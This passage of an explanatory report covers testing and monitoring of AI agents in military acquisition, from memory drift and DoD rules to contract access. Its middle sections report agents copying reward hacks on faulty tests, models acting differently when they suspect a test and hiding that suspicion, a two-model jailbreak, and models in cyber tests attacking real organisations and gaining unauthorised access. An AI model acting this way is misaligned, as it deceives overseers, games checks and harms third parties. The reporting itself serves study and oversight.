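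This variation can also be larger than the effect a tester is trying to measure. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating several agents. In seven of them, the reported effect was smaller than the ordinary difference between runs.

### The watch officer's picture

In a scenario from Richard and colleagues, an agent maintains a picture of the sea around a group of warships. It combines data from radar, aircraft, acoustic sensors and allies, and requests more data from particular platforms where it finds gaps. When one officer goes off watch, the next takes over the picture, which mixes what the sensors observed with what the agent inferred from earlier observations and doesn't mark which is which.

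For example, the agent might notice a slow contact near fishing grounds at night and store the note "fishing vessel". In the morning, the relieving officer sees the contact labelled as a fishing vessel and has no particular reason to send a helicopter. The agent may also stop asking for radar data on the contact, and so miss the evidence that would correct its guess.

Nobody has changed the software, so the usual rules don't call for a new test. The configuration records still match the system that testers approved, even though the agent now acts on a memory that did not exist then. The owner could freeze the memory, but the officers want the agent because it carries information from one watch to the next.

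### Eight assumptions and ten narrower claims

The watch officer's problem is one of several that Richard and colleagues derive from a review of existing practice. They screened 26 documents on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, mainly from US, UK and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists. They then identified eight assumptions, in four groups, that these practices make about the system under test, and argue that agents weaken all eight.

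| Group | Assumption | How an agent can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can divide behaviour into classes and sample each one | Two transfers of a unit look alike, but one leaves the main force unprotected just before an attack |
| | Testers know the inputs in advance | The agent chooses which sensors and databases to query |
| | The set of connected tools and platforms stays fixed | An ally's system joins during an operation |
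| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | Early differences affect every later step |
| | Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | The memory grows without a new version |
| | The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders priorities, perhaps because it misread the commander's intent |
| Composability | Tests of the parts predict the behaviour of the whole | Sound plans for supply, strikes and reconnaissance assume different positions for the same troops |
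| Supervisability | An operator can understand the system and stop it in time | The agent proposes changes faster than an officer can review them |

Richard and colleagues inferred these problems from how agents and test methods work, without running trials. They also relied on public documents, which leave out classified programs and much informal practice. Their reasoning is still convincing for memory and for inputs chosen during a run, because both problems follow directly from how such agents operate. How well the assumptions hold depends on the agent's design. More of them would hold for an agent with a fixed set of tools whose owner clears its memory every night.

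Richard and colleagues propose replacing broad claims about a whole system with ten narrower ones. These leave out supervisability, which needs studies of human operators.

| Claim | Possible method | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can be trusted in a stated role and setting | Sample scenarios from a declared envelope | An opponent won't stay inside the envelope |
| Testers can recognise a bad plan behind a good answer | Review runs step by step | Labelling is slow, and model judges make errors |
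| Software checks serious actions against rules first | Put a rule checker between the model and its tools | A commander's goal is vaguer than a rule |
| Testers can tell a real change from normal variation | Repeat runs under fixed conditions | Averages can hide instability on particular tasks |
| Testers can find the cause of a change and judge whether it was justified | Logs, replay and altered memories | Few systems record where each memory came from |
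| Corrections reach everything that depends on the corrected fact, in time | Trace and repair summaries and copies | Harm may occur before every copy changes |
| Evidence about the parts also holds for the group | Test the group in several arrangements | Methods for attacking whole groups are immature |
| Testers can observe and describe the messages between agents | Distort messages and watch the effects | The messages are free text with no fixed specification |
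| Testers can trace a group's failure and follow its spread | Plant known faults | Checks may pass a well-formed message that is wrong |
| Testers can detect new abilities or goals that emerge in the group | Monitor many measures of behaviour | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

### Measuring change in an agent

Richard and colleagues would first measure how much an agent's behaviour normally varies. Testers would run the same task many times with the same model, settings, tools and starting memory, and record every action. If the drone agent sends between 8 and 14 queries per summary over 50 such runs, a later run with only 3 deserves a closer look, even if its summary is correct.

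The owner can then compare the fielded agent's actions with that baseline. One framework that Richard and colleagues describe uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two sets of proportions, p and q, lie from their average m:

JSD = ½ Σ p log<sub>2</sub>(p/m) + ½ Σ q log<sub>2</sub>(q/m)

The result is 0 for identical proportions and 1 for proportions with no overlap. Suppose the maritime agent sent 50 per cent of its queries to radar in the baseline, 30 per cent to aircraft and 20 per cent to allies, and this week's figures are 80, 15 and 5. The divergence is about 0.08. If ordinary weeks differ from the baseline by only about 0.01, something has changed, but the cause could be bad weather grounding the aircraft rather than a change in the agent.

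Monitors that continually update their baseline can miss a slow decline, because each week's small drop becomes part of the new baseline. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a fixed reference as well.

To find the cause of a change, testers can replay a recorded run, giving the agent saved responses from its tools instead of live ones. They can then alter one response at a time and see where the run departs from the original. If the agent makes a tool call that it didn't make in the recorded run, the tester has no saved response to give it.

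Testers can also vary the memory. They might run the maritime agent on the same morning's data with its full memory, with an empty one, and with everything except the note about the fishing vessel. If the contact becomes "unknown" only when the note is missing, and this holds over repeated runs, the note was responsible. Deleting the note from the deployed agent may not correct the picture, because summaries and other agents' memories may contain copies.

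The owner could keep a copy of the agent exactly as the testers approved it, with its original memory, and regularly give it a sample of the fielded agent's live inputs. If their outputs differ by more than normal variation, the fielded agent's stored memories are a likely reason.

The expiry conditions that Richard and colleagues recommend could also cover memory. Approval of the maritime agent might lapse after 30 days of accumulated memory, or sooner if the agent gains a new tool or moves outside its baseline. The 30-day limit would be little more than a guess, because they regard how much change should trigger retesting as a main unresolved question.

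Some of these methods have experimental support. Repeated trials have shown that agents' success rates vary substantially on identical tasks, and researchers have linked an agent's behaviour to its memory by comparing it with a copy that had no memory. In another study, behaviour monitors detected four types of anomaly, including goal drift and sudden rises in cost, faster than fixed thresholds did. Evaluators can also now record and replay a run. The frozen twin, and approvals that lapse when an agent's behaviour changes, are still proposals, though aviation and nuclear power offer models for such approvals. Many of the methods have not yet been validated in military command, where an opponent may be feeding the agent false information.

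### Cheating that spreads between agents

Testing agents separately can miss behaviour that appears only when they work together. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, compared with less than 3 per cent from either model alone.

Groups of agents can also go wrong without an attacker. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade tricks such as recognising the test and returning the expected answer, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' earlier work, which usually labelled code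 "accepted" if it passed the visible tests.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| Team instructions and an empty record | 33% |
| A record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A record containing an accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat in the record after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The reviewer had rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them also cheated. Vaid traced the 33 per cent cheating rate in new teams largely to one sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Lone agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

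Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each network had one planted cheater and no "accepted" labels. Cheating rose from 11 per cent of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Other differences between the agents may explain part of that gap, so the experiments in which Vaid chose what each agent saw are better evidence of causation.

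Cheating sometimes carried over to new problems. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figure was 39 per cent. Stored notes can evidently change an agent's behaviour, but these passed on little of the cheating. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

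Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early enough. In one experiment with an unlabelled record and a single cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But when the record had already labelled the cheat "accepted", 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

Models differed too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid mentions another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so this result can't be generalised to all Claude models. About 80 per cent of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. It is unknown how often such cheating starts in real teams.

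Even so, an owner who had tested that OpenAI model alone and measured 7 per cent would have predicted its behaviour in a team very poorly. A better test is possible without a whole network, because Vaid produced most of the effect by showing one agent a planted record. This takes little more work than testing the agent alone.

### Models that suspect a test

An agent's behaviour can also depend on what researchers call evaluation awareness, which is its recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. The vehicle finder can't have this awareness, but a language model may respond to clues such as an invented company name or a convenient opportunity to cheat. Military exercises often contain a plainer clue, the word "exercise" in their messages.

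If suspicion alters behaviour, the test conditions no longer represent the conditions of use. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5 per cent of runs when it suspects a test and 30 per cent when it doesn't. It suspects a test in 90 per cent of tests and 10 per cent of real tasks. Testers will measure a failure rate of

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 30 = 7.5 per cent,

but the rate in real use will be

0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 30 = 27.5 per cent.

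The 20-point gap is the difference in how often the model suspects a test (80 points) multiplied by the difference suspicion makes to its behaviour (25 points). If either is zero, there is no gap. Frequent suspicion is therefore a reason to investigate a test result, but not enough to reject it.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, tests new models before their release and recently examined a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) says that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended, which makes it more important to monitor them in use. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that the institute also found that models sometimes behaved differently when monitored. The technical report behind these findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill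 and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), concludes that many of the properties that help overseers catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than expected.

The rate at which a model suspects a test during testing is useful only when compared with the same rate in real use. If a model were equally suspicious in ordinary conversations, its test results could still predict its behaviour. However, models do seem to tell the two settings apart. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a published assessment of the model, Anthropic reports that the model's internal states largely distinguish tests from real use.

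Testers cannot reliably tell how often a model suspects it is being tested by reading what it writes. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes UK AISI's tests of the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. That model correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. A tester who relied on these disclosures would have concluded that the newer model recognised tests less often.

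Anthropic therefore examined the internals of Mythos 5.2 as well. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the procedure from the November 2026 system card. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each test transcript, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test appears to have shaped a concrete choice or action. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

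Anthropic still rated the risk from misalignment as low, and Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a detailed commentary on the system card. But cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. This is a strong objection, because the 43 per cent figure measures how often awareness mattered, not how much. In August, Anthropic had acknowledged a related uncertainty in its *Risk Report* (2026), which listed among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

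### How much does suspicion change?

Evaluators can measure the effect by giving a model the same task with and without a clue that it is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a short experiment using a task that tempted models to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but with stricter safeguards, took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 7 per cent when a line at the start announced a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent.

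Fable 5.2 also cheated in only about 10 per cent of runs across a wider set of such traps, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5.5. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws. One possible explanation is that the model had become better at spotting traps without becoming more honest to the same degree. However, peralice tried the added line in only one environment and calls the results very tentative. Anthropic had found that evaluation awareness had only modest effects on Sonnet 5's behaviour.

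Suspicion of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In the OpenAI study *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in safety tests and in comparable real situations. All six made the right decision less often in the tests. The gaps were largest in the models that most often wrote down a mistaken idea of the test's purpose.

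Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were in a test made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective raised the success rate substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered it. This may help to explain why peralice's line, which announced a test and mentioned that it measured behaviour, had such a large effect, although the models and tasks were different.

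### Realistic tests and evidence from real use

If models recognise tests by their artificial details, testers can try to remove those details, for example by using recorded missions, the normal tools, and tasks as long and untidy as real ones. But a more realistic test may also be able to do more harm. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, UK AISI left internet access on, as was then its standard practice, and ran Claude Mythos 5 without its usual safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. UK AISI no longer allows internet access in its cyber tests by default.

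The model had mistaken a real situation for a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulations and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

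Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model seems to think it is in a simulation. Their advice is sound, because a model that can mistake real people for simulated ones may behave just as badly outside the test. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model suspects it is being tested. UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the competing explanations as improved training and awareness of being tested.

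Testers can also mistake a live environment for a simulated one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. The models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the set containing the fourth case. A later search started with about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found no further cases of similar severity.

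Records of real use can be searched in much the same way, and they contain no test for the model to recognise. OpenAI has begun to track the gap that Hsu and Arnesen measured, which should help it learn which tests predict behaviour in practice. Searching records works best for decisions that arise often. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks will probably go unseen in the first few thousand, and when it does appear, it causes actual harm. Reviewers also need to recognise the failure, which is difficult if the agent's summary looks correct.

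Before a war, an army has little real use of a military command agent to learn from, because the agent would mostly take part in exercises, where the messages may reveal that nothing is at stake. Testers could run two isolated copies of the agent on the same recorded exercise, remove the word "exercise" from the messages to one copy, and compare their actions over repeated runs. A difference in behaviour would reveal a problem, but similar behaviour would not rule one out, because the agent may still have recognised the exercise from something else, such as the invented name of the enemy.

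## What US defence acquisition rules require

The Pentagon's procedures for the operational testing of AI cover a product like the vehicle finder, but not yet agents built on language models. The procedures require the program's staff to test the system before fielding it, plan how to monitor it afterwards, and decide what will make them test it again.

US law requires operational testing of major weapons before full production and assigns an independent official to oversee it. Under the law, Department of Defense (DoD) directives and instructions set department-wide policy, manuals set procedures, and guidebooks offer advice. The manual on AI, DoD Manual 5000.101, took effect on 9 December 2024 alongside *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which sets the general policy for operational and live fire testing. Live fire testing examines how well a system survives an attack and, for a weapon,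 how much damage it does.

### Who tests at each stage

A new system starts with a written military need, such as finding vehicles from the air faster than analysts can alone. In January 2026, the Joint Forces Requirement Process replaced JCIDS as the Pentagon's way of approving such needs, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*.

A program manager is then responsible for turning the need into a product, on time and within budget. A more senior official, the milestone decision authority, decides at set points whether the program may continue.

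The developer tests the product first, usually with every new version. Government developmental testers then check it against its specification. For some of the largest programs, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering must approve the strategy for these tests.

A separate agency within each service, such as the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center, is responsible for operational testing. The separation matters because a program manager with a deadline has a reason to want good results.

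The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose staff the Pentagon cut sharply in 2025, is outside the military services. The director seldom runs tests, but approves the operational test plans of major programs and of any others on an oversight list. A cheap software product like the vehicle finder might never be on that list, in which case the service's own test agency would be its most independent tester.

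### The master plan

The main document in this process is the test and evaluation master plan. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.100* (2024) describes it as an agreement between the program manager and everyone with a stake in the testing about what they will test, how much and why. The program manager sets up a team of testers and other specialists, who write the plan early enough to influence the contract. The team updates the plan at each later decision, as appropriate, and after major changes to the program's funding or the system's capabilities.

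The plan has to cover four qualities. Effectiveness is whether a unit can accomplish its mission with the system. Suitability is whether the system is practical to use day to day, and includes reliability, training, workload and users' trust. Survivability is how well the system withstands attacks, including attacks on its AI components, and how quickly it recovers. Lethality applies only to weapons.

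At the centre of the plan is a table called the integrated decision support key, which links each decision to the results the system needs first and to the tests or simulations that will supply them. A simplified, invented version for the vehicle finder might look like this:

| Decision | Result needed | Source of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Begin flight tests | 85 per cent recall, running on the drone's own computer | The developer's tests, repeated by government testers |
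| Lend the system to one unit | 90 per cent recall across the declared envelope | Independent test set |
| Field it generally | Crews find more vehicles with it than without it | Exercise with an opposing force |
| Release a retrained version | 90 per cent recall in every approved condition, with few new misses | Regression test and new flights |

Writing down the required results before anyone sees a score makes it harder to lower the standard later. A traditional program could most easily leave out the last row, because that row is written for a product that is expected to keep changing after the main decision to field it.

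The team assesses the risks to the mission, the users and the program, and uses that assessment to set the scope of testing. Programs on faster acquisition routes, including those for software and urgent needs, have their own versions of the plan.

### What Manual 5000.101 adds after fielding

The Department of Defense manual on AI requires operational testing to keep pace with the model's development and to continue into "operations and sustainment", the period when troops use the system and engineers maintain it. Several of its provisions turn that principle into tasks:

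| Provision | Who has the task | Possible form for the vehicle finder |
|---|---|---|
| A system monitoring plan | The team writing the master plan | Label 400 random mission images a week and run 300 stored probes every night |
| Criteria that trigger new tests | Program manager | A weekly error rate above 14.5 per cent, a new camera or a new region |
| A list of measures to evaluate again | The team writing the master plan | Recall for each type of vehicle, and false alarms per flight |
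| Records of data and model versions | Operational and live fire testers | The version and settings behind every box the detector draws |
| Timely detection of data drift | Operational and live fire testers | A comparison of new photographs with those in the test |
| Support for alerts and a return to earlier versions | Operational and live fire testers | The previous model stored on every drone |

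The manual lists new sensors, new data and a changing threat as reasons to evaluate a system again, so it covers changes both in the system and in the outside world. The program manager must also consider whether the program can build data pipelines to update the model as missions change, since a rule that prompts retesting is of limited use if nobody can send the developer photographs of the new conditions.

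Version records matter even before fielding. Testers have to state when and how often the developer trains the model, including any training during a test event. Suppose the vehicle finder finds 425 of 500 vehicles in the first week of a flight test, the developer retrains it over the weekend, and it finds 475 of 500 in the second week. The overall result is 90 per cent of 1,000 vehicles, but the first version found 85 per cent and the retrained version, which is the one fielded, found 95 per cent of only 500 vehicles.

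The manual also calls for checking whether operators can tell when the system has left its expected performance envelope. Any restriction on its use depends on this. Live fire testers must try techniques aimed at AI, including poisoned data, deceptive inputs and attempts to extract information from the system. An opponent who copied the vehicle finder could test camouflage nets against the copy until one defeated it.

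These obligations are useful, but many leave the hard choices to the program. The manual doesn't specify how quickly a program must detect drift for the detection to count as timely. In the earlier control-chart example, the average wait for an alarm was nearly eight weeks with 100 labelled images a week and less than two weeks with 400, yet both owners could claim to comply.

The manual's glossary also doesn't define "data drift". Read narrowly, the term means a change in the inputs, and a program could meet the requirement with software that compares new photographs with old ones. Such software would miss plywood decoys that look exactly like real trucks in photographs. The broader duty to evaluate again when the threat changes should cover decoys, but only if somebody learns that they exist.

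The manual also doesn't specify who labels the images each week. It requires testers to "support" monitoring of the fielded system and the program manager to plan for its upkeep. A good monitoring plan would name the unit that does the labelling. The manual lists the ability to return to an earlier version only as an example of what testers should support, so a program could argue that another safeguard was enough.

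### What the manual leaves out

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the correct answers, and for now excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning.

This limit can leave parts of a product uncovered. Suppose the vehicle finder gains a language model that writes reports for the analyst and a flight planner trained by reinforcement learning. The detector is still covered, but the report writer and the planner are not, although a badly worded report could mislead a commander as easily as a missed truck could. The manual tells testers to account for "hallucinations", the made-up output that language models are known for, but it gives no method for testing a text generator.

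The general instruction still requires testing of the excluded systems. Testers can borrow the manual's monitoring plan, retest criteria and version records, which suit a language model as well as a detector. But testers have no official procedure for the problems that agents create, such as an accumulating memory or a model that recognises tests.

The December 2024 text appears to still be in force. A June 2026 copy of the Defense Acquisition University log shows no revision, but this is weak evidence because the log has never listed this manual. The log does list the parent instruction and shows no change to it since 2024.

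The Pentagon may well revise these rules. In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy for AI in national security and orders the Pentagon to bring its relevant policies into line and review them every year. The memorandum also gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI, including methods for maintaining high-security systems in use. The methods go to White House officials first and will be published only "where appropriate", so outside researchers may never see some of them.

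### Weapons that choose their own targets

Weapons have an additional set of rules. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. In a semi-autonomous system, an operator selects the individual targets or a specific group of them. The same detector can therefore face very different rules depending on what surrounds it:

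| Use of the detector | How the directive treats it |
|---|---|
| On an unarmed drone, showing boxes to an analyst | The directive doesn't apply |
| On an armed drone, suggesting targets from which an operator chooses | Semi-autonomous: testing and monitoring rules apply, but no senior review |
| On a supervised system that defends a crewed ship against incoming drones | Autonomous, but exempt from senior review |
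| On a drone that finds and attacks trucks by itself | Autonomous, with senior review before formal development and again before fielding |

The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff conduct both reviews. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the second. Before approving a weapon for fielding, they must verify that a regime is in place to monitor changes in the environment, the data inputs and how people use the weapon. These changes correspond closely to the causes of drift outside the system.

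The reviewers must also see evidence that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The requirement is sensible, but a hurried correction can break something else.

After initial operational testing, further changes must undergo appropriate testing to show that they haven't degraded critical safety features. The directive particularly emphasises "operating states", which for an attack drone might be searching, tracking, waiting for permission and attacking. An update that let the drone go straight from tracking to attacking would change the table of permitted transitions between states, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation could order a new operational test of the whole system.

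That approach suits conventional control software better than a learned detector. Retraining may change which objects the drone classifies as trucks without changing any state or transition. The general rule on testing changes still applies, but a program that monitored only the states would miss the update's most dangerous effect.

A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ "substantially" enough from those already approved to fall outside the approval's scope. The directive doesn't set a threshold for a substantial difference. A developer might consider a detector retrained with a few thousand extra photographs a minor revision, while a tester who found that it now attacks buses might consider it a different weapon. File size and training time are poor guides to such effects, so it would be better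 to base the decision on changes in the weapon's behaviour.

The clause also covers only modified versions. If an opponent introduces decoys and nobody changes the weapon, the directive doesn't clearly require another senior review. It does require the service that owns the weapon to identify when a new environment requires more testing, and it directs commanders to use weapons in ways consistent with their testing and approval.

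The unarmed drone's exemption is also open to question. An analyst may pass its detections to an artillery unit within minutes, so missing a school bus among the trucks would matter as much as it would on an armed drone. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, discusses treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. This would bring software like the vehicle finder closer to being covered by the rules for weapons, but it could also impose those rules on many ordinary sensors.

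The rules above come from the January 2023 version of the directive, and some details may change. The memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and ordered annual reviews after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending.

It is also hard to judge how well the reviews work. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Although the required checks are public, readers cannot learn how often officials have sent a weapon back.

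### Guidebooks, toolkits and Britain's alternative

The Department of Defense's guidebook on developmental testing, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), fills in some of the practical detail. It sets out four steps, the last of which is tracking the fielded system. According to its foreword, measuring how people work with an AI system during development is critical to avoiding costly rework. For example, if analysts in early trials ignore boxes that flicker from frame to frame, the developer can fix the problem before anyone builds the final display.

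A companion guidebook from September 2025 covers autonomous systems. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation* page of the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering lists both. Unlike a manual, neither guidebook is binding, so a program can decide how closely to follow them.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office supplements the acquisition rules with frameworks and software. Its 2024 frameworks separately cover the model, its integration into a larger system, the people who use it and operational testing. The office also develops shared tools for testing computer-vision models, so that each program doesn't have to write its own. Its Responsible AI Toolkit provides assessments and templates for recording risks and decisions throughout a project's life.

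A service may lack the people to carry out testing advice. In a 2023 study, the National Academies concluded that the Air Force had not yet established standard practices for testing AI, and recommended that it appoint a senior champion with the authority and resources to do so. This is a reasonable remedy because the problem crosses many programs, and a single program manager has little reason to pay for a shared image library that will mostly benefit the next program.

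In Britain, the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI published in November 2024, applies to AI across defence, not just to supervised learning. It covers a system's whole life and makes senior officers responsible for ethical risk. A British owner of the drone's report writer therefore can't assume it is exempt. The American manual is more useful for planning tests because it specifies test sets, version records and retest criteria.

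### What the contract lets testers do

Testers can't get files that the government has no right to obtain, so the Department of Defense manual tells them to work with the program manager on the contract. They should seek access to the developer's training and validation data, trained parameters, training settings and computing environment, as well as documents on safety and on how the software connects to other components.

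The difference between one contract and another can be large:

| What the government obtains | What testers can do | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model on the vendor's servers | Submit inputs, score the outputs and repeat stored probes | Keeping the tested version after the vendor withdraws it |
| A copy of the trained model | Freeze it, check its fingerprint, rerun old tests and restore it after a bad update | Finding out whether test images resemble the training images |
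| The model, its training data and its settings | Check for overlap, look for untested conditions and hire another company to retrain it | Paying for the rights and protecting the files |

Some of the manual's requirements can't be checked without the training data. An independent test set must share no items with the training set, but testers can't confirm this if the developer keeps the training set secret. They could ask the developer to compare the two sets, but they would have to reveal the test images. A trusted third party could hold both sets and report only the matches.

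The manual also suggests measuring how similar the test data are to the training data. Suppose the vehicle finder found 93 per cent of 2,000 test vehicles, and 1,600 of them stood in villages that also appear in the training photographs. If it found 96 per cent of those 1,600, it found only 81 per cent of the other 400. The second figure is the better guide to how it will do in a new region, but testers can calculate it only if they know where the training photographs were taken.

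Developers have legitimate reasons to resist giving the government full access. Training data may be their most valuable asset, and some of it may come from customers or suppliers who never agreed to share it. The best companies may also decline to bid if the government insists on everything. A copy of the model and a searchable description of the training data may be enough for a detector that helps an analyst, but the argument for full access is much stronger when the model selects targets.

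The White House memorandum requires agencies to use contract clauses or other means to ensure that no company can "materially modify" a system troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. It also forbids arrangements that let a company disable or degrade such a system.

The memorandum followed a dispute earlier in 2026 in which Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Pentagon's response as "unprecedented coercive actions". The clause about modifications also solves an ordinary testing problem, because an owner can't run a regression test on an unannounced update.

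The clause will work only if the contract defines "material". A vendor might consider a two-sentence change to a model's instructions too small to report, although a change of about that size measurably reduced Claude Code's performance in April 2026. It would be safer to require notice of every change to the model, its instructions or the software that runs it. The contract could then base the amount of retesting on how much each change affects results on stored probes. It might also require the vendor to give 30 days' notice and keep the old version available for 90 days, so testers can run the two versions side by side.

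The Pentagon's policy is to fund operational testing during operations and sustainment as well as before fielding, but the manual doesn't set aside a budget for it. If labelling one image takes three minutes, 400 images a week take 20 hours, or half of one analyst's working time. This costs little compared with a drone fleet, but someone has to pay for it every week, including during long stretches when it finds nothing. If the test team disbands after fielding, nobody is left to carry out the monitoring plan. The program manager can reduce this risk by including labelling, storage and a fixed number of retest flights in the contract and the long-term budget from the start.

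### From the plan to a triggered retest

Suppose the vehicle finder's program follows all of these rules. Before choosing a developer, the team writes a master plan with the required results, the monitoring plan and the retest criteria. The contract gives the government a copy of every trained model and access to the training photographs. The service's operational test agency collects its own photographs and keeps them from the developer.

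Version 2.1 finds 93 per cent of the 2,000 vehicles in the independent test, and a reconnaissance unit does better with it than without it in an exercise. The service fields it on unarmed drones, so the directive on autonomous weapons doesn't apply. An analyst labels 400 mission images a week, and the error rate stays near its baseline of 10 per cent for five months.

Then the opponent begins hiding trucks under a new kind of net. The error rate is 13 per cent in the first week and 17 per cent in the second, which is above the limit of 14.5 per cent. The results of the nightly probes are unchanged, so the detector is probably still the version that passed the test. Going back to version 2.0 won't help, because it wasn't trained on images of the net either. The program manager tells crews to search the full photographs themselves in the affected area and notifies the test agency.

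A badly written trigger might not have led to a retest here, because the detector still finds 93 per cent of vehicles without camouflage, the only vehicles the declared envelope covers. A developer could fairly say that the product meets its specification. The retest happens because the program tied its trigger to errors on actual missions, which matter to the unit even if the product meets its specification.

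The developer retrains the model on photographs of the nets, and the test agency runs version 2.2 on the original 2,000 vehicles. Version 2.1 found 1,860 of them, and a rule allows the new version to miss no more than 1 per cent of those, or 18 vehicles. It misses 31, mostly small vans, so the agency rejects it. The developer adds more vans to the training data, and the next version misses 12.

The agency then tests the new version on 150 netted trucks from flights the developer has never seen. It finds 120, or 80 per cent, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way. That is far better than before but short of the 90 per cent required elsewhere. The service, not the testers, must decide whether to approve nets as a new condition with a lower standard or tell crews to keep searching by hand. It approves the lower standard, the team updates the master plan, and version 2.1 stays on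 every drone in case the new one fails.

If the service later wants to arm the drones and let them attack whatever the detector finds, this evidence won't be enough. An 80 per cent recall doesn't measure how many of the detector's reports are false alarms, such as school buses. The new weapon would also need senior review before formal development and again before fielding.

Even the simple update took eight weeks: two before the alarm, and six for labelling, two rounds of retraining and the tests.

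## The dispute over testing at the speed of deployment

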